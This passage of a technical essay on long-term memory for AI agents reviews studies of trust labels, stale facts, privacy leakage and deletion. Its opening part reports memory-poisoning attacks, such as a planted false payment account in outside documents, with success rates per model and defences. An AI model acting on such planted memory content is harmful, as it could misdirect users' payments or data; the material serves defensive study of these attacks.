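A label can also go into the prompt for the model to read. This works well with some models and badly with others, as Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, found by running six current models as a simulated office assistant. Each model encountered 150 planted items in outside documents, such as a false payment account for a supplier. In one condition the model saw a label marking each memory as trusted or untrusted. In another, the software also prevented untrusted memories from starting an action, such as a payment, unless the user confirmed it. The results were as follows, in percent:

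| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests completed without asking the user, no attacker: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 | 95 | 82 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 | 98 | 90 | 86 |
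| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 89 | 75 | 86 |

In the 5% of attacks that still succeeded against Llama, the simulated user always approved a bad request. The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

When the prompt contained both a trusted and an untrusted entry and the model used one of them, it used the trusted one in all 990 cases. The failures occurred when there was no trusted entry. With no defence, planted values for details the user had never given succeeded 44% to 100% of the time on five of the six models. The missing due date is one such detail, and an attacker could plant a date before the model guessed one.

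These labels worked much better than the source names in Kwon's access test, where adding "A user states" barely changed most models' behaviour. The models in Motwani's test are newer, but the label was also more explicit, since "untrusted" indicates how to treat the memory rather than just where it came from.

Labels are useful only if they stay accurate as the system rewrites its memories. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) shows that untrusted text can acquire a trusted label by passing through the agent's own summary. Up to 68% of such attacks succeeded against existing defences, but none did when the system based the label on the text's origin when it was first stored and kept that label through later rewriting. Wording is not a reliable substitute for these labels. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) points out that a planted statement can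 get a high score just because it sounds confident.

In Motwani's labels-only condition, a merged entry took the lowest trust level among its sources, so a fact the user had stated could become untrusted after merging with an email. Models that followed the labels then asked the user for that fact again. This is why labels without enforcement hurt some models more than enforcement did. The enforced version never merged trusted and untrusted entries.

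### How Zep keeps track of sources

Zep's memory product stores each original message, document or record unchanged as an "episode" and links every extracted fact to all the episodes that contributed to it (Zep, 2026). If the system later identifies "J. Smith" and "John Smith" as the same person, the merged entry keeps the links from both. A developer can tag an episode when it enters the system, for example as verified, and every fact derived from it inherits the tag.

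A fact with both verified and unverified sources still requires a judgement about whether to rely on it. In Zep's example, a patient's penicillin allergy appears in a health record, a lab report and a chat with the patient. Even an unverified mention should block a penicillin prescription, because missing a real allergy could be deadly. But a record that the patient has consented to a procedure should be relied on only if every source is verified.

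*Citation Needed* (Chalef, 2026), a talk by Zep's founder published with editorial notes, leaves that choice to the application. According to the notes, Zep's search filter accepts a fact if at least one of its episodes matches. A developer who filters for "verified" would therefore get a consent record that also has two unverified sources, and would have to check those separately.

### Quotes that have gone out of date

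Suppose the user says in turn 40 that the lease gives a deposit of $450. The quote from turn 12 is still exact and still links to the right message. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) defines a stale memory as one whose content a newer record has withdrawn, so a memory can be stale even when its link is correct. Checking the quote against turn 12 again would not reveal that turn 40 had superseded it.

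An outdated memory can be worse than none. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, built tasks in which the right choice reverses partway through, so that whatever worked before now fails. They compared a memory that keeps everything active with no memory, and with their own system, which withdraws contradicted entries but archives them. The first three rows give success rates after the reversal, and the last gives accuracy on a public benchmark of updated facts:

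| Test | Everything stays active | No memory | Contradicted entries withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool, simulated | 0.210 | 0.309 | 0.950 |
| Choosing a tool, real files | 0.203 | 0.298 | 0.950 |
| User preferences | 0.138 | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| MemoryAgentBench, single facts | 0.583 | – | 0.890 |

The first three tests used fixed programs in place of a language model, to isolate the effect of memory. A language model that saw both "$400" and "$450" with their dates might well choose the newer one. The tests also supplied clear categories, so the system could easily tell when two entries were about the same thing. The fourth test did use a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and keeping everything active still lowered its score by about 31 points. In that test, simply replacing the old fact with the latest one worked as well as the full system.

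TEPA withdraws an entry only after repeated contradictions. If later evidence has supported the entry $s$ times and contradicted it $f$ times, the system estimates the chance that it is still valid as

$$q=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

It withdraws the entry when $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or sooner if recent attempts mostly fail. This rule is sensible for a tool that sometimes fails by chance, but it would be too slow for the deposit, where one clear message about the lease should be enough to withdraw the entry.

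### Validity dates and superseded records

Zep attaches dates to each fact. The valid_at field records when the fact became true, and invalid_at records when it stopped being true. The editorial notes on Chalef's talk describe a third field, expired_at, for when the system learned of the change. If the landlord raised the deposit on 1 March and the user mentioned it on 10 March, the old $400 fact would have an invalid_at date of 1 March and an expired_at date of 10 March. Zep also links the old fact to the message that ended it. A grounding quote could have the same fields, plus a pointer to the quote that replaced it.

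Keeping the old record lets the system answer questions about the past. In the simulated coding project, LEDGER, which keeps each value with its dates, answered 69 of 93 historical questions correctly, while Mem0, which overwrote old values, answered 27. But a system should show superseded values to the answering model only when the question is about the past. *Ground Truth First* reports that displaying them at recall brought stale answers back.

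A system may have these fields and still not use them well. *Ground Truth First* cites a 2025 benchmark of updated facts on which Zep scored 7% and Mem0 18%. Behaviour can also change between versions of the same software. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two releases of a memory library and found that the newer one no longer replaces old facts by default, but stores every version. Adding a small program with no language model improved the two releases' scores by 18.0 and 36.7 points.

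A system can also retire a fact that is still true. In one case from *Ground Truth First*, the system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, and an entry about a passing cold then replaced it. The quote about the allergy would survive in the archive, but an ordinary search wouldn't return it. Conversely, if the user moves and never tells the assistant, no message will contradict the old address. The most the system can do is give the quote's date, so that the model can answer "as of March" instead of treating the address as current.

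### What exact wording does to privacy

Researchers at Workday, a business software company, measured how much personal information different forms of memory expose. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, inserted random secret codes into 500 LongMemEval histories and then tried to get the agent to reveal them. They also asked ordinary questions to see how much useful memory each form preserved. Averaged over different retrieval settings, the results were as follows, in percent:

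| What the system stores | Gemma 3 12B: codes revealed | Useful questions answered | GPT-4o-mini: codes revealed | Useful questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's exact turns | 73 | 57 | 70 | 59 |
| Key facts | 29 | 52 | 28 | 54 |
| One sentence per session | 27 | 50 | 2 | 52 |

Extracting key facts cut leakage by about 60% and lowered useful recall by about five points. But the codes were random strings with no use in later conversations, so an extractor was unlikely to keep them. It is more likely to keep ordinary private information, and a fact such as "The user has diabetes" is as sensitive as the sentence it came from. The test counted only exact matches, so it wouldn't have detected such a paraphrase.

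The study didn't test extracted facts with grounding quotes. Their leakage would presumably fall between the first two rows, depending on how long the quotes are. A longer quote makes it easier to tell what the user meant, and so to check whether the quote supports the fact, but it is also more likely to include something unrelated and private, such as the sister's loan.

### Deleting every copy

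When a user asks an assistant to forget something, deleting the original message isn't enough. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 50 histories. With key-fact memories, Gemma still revealed 21% of the codes after the system deleted only the original text, the same as with no deletion. GPT-4o-mini revealed 22%. Leakage fell to zero when the system also rewrote the extracted copies from cleaned text, removed them or blacked out the code.

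Those figures are fairly low only because extraction had already dropped most of the codes. A grounding quote that contained a code would preserve it in full, so deleting only the transcript would leave an exact copy in the record. The same words may also be in overlapping verbatim chunks, summaries and other memories that quote the same turn. Storing only the quote's character positions would avoid this copy, but deleting the message would then delete the quote too.

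Source links help find the copies, though a rule designed for facts isn't strict enough for quotes. Zep removes a fact only when no source still supports it. If $S(f)$ is the set of episodes behind a fact $f$, and the user deletes episode $e$, the fact survives when

$$S(f)\setminus\{e\}\neq\varnothing.$$

In the penicillin example, the system correctly keeps the allergy in memory after the patient's chat is deleted, because the health record and lab report still support it. But it has to delete any quote from the chat. It would then need to find a new quote in one of the remaining sources and check that the quote supports the memory as worded.

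Zep acknowledges that its deletion also has gaps. Deleting an episode doesn't rewrite summaries that other episodes still support, so these can retain information from the deleted episode. Any older fact that the deleted episode had marked as invalid also stays invalid. Deleting the message about the $450 lease would therefore leave no current deposit on record and no explanation of what had happened to the old one.

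People rarely identify the exact message they want to delete and are more likely to write something like "forget what I told you about the deposit". Islam and colleagues tested such requests on 512 questions. The deleted value still reached the model 46 times when the prompt contained the full history and 18 times with Mem0, which then repeated it to the user 17 times. The versions tested could delete only by message number, so another setup might do better.

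LEDGER let no deleted value through. It works out which facts the request describes, erases their current and past values, and keeps a marker showing that something was deleted, but not what. The version that also stores original turns removes every turn that mentions an erased value, along with some that only name the subject. This probably removes harmless details too, but the researchers didn't measure how many. It can still miss a turn if the extractor never captured the value and the turn doesn't name the subject. Deletion also doesn't reach earlier backups, cached responses or logs, all of which could contain copies of quotes if the system puts them in its prompts.
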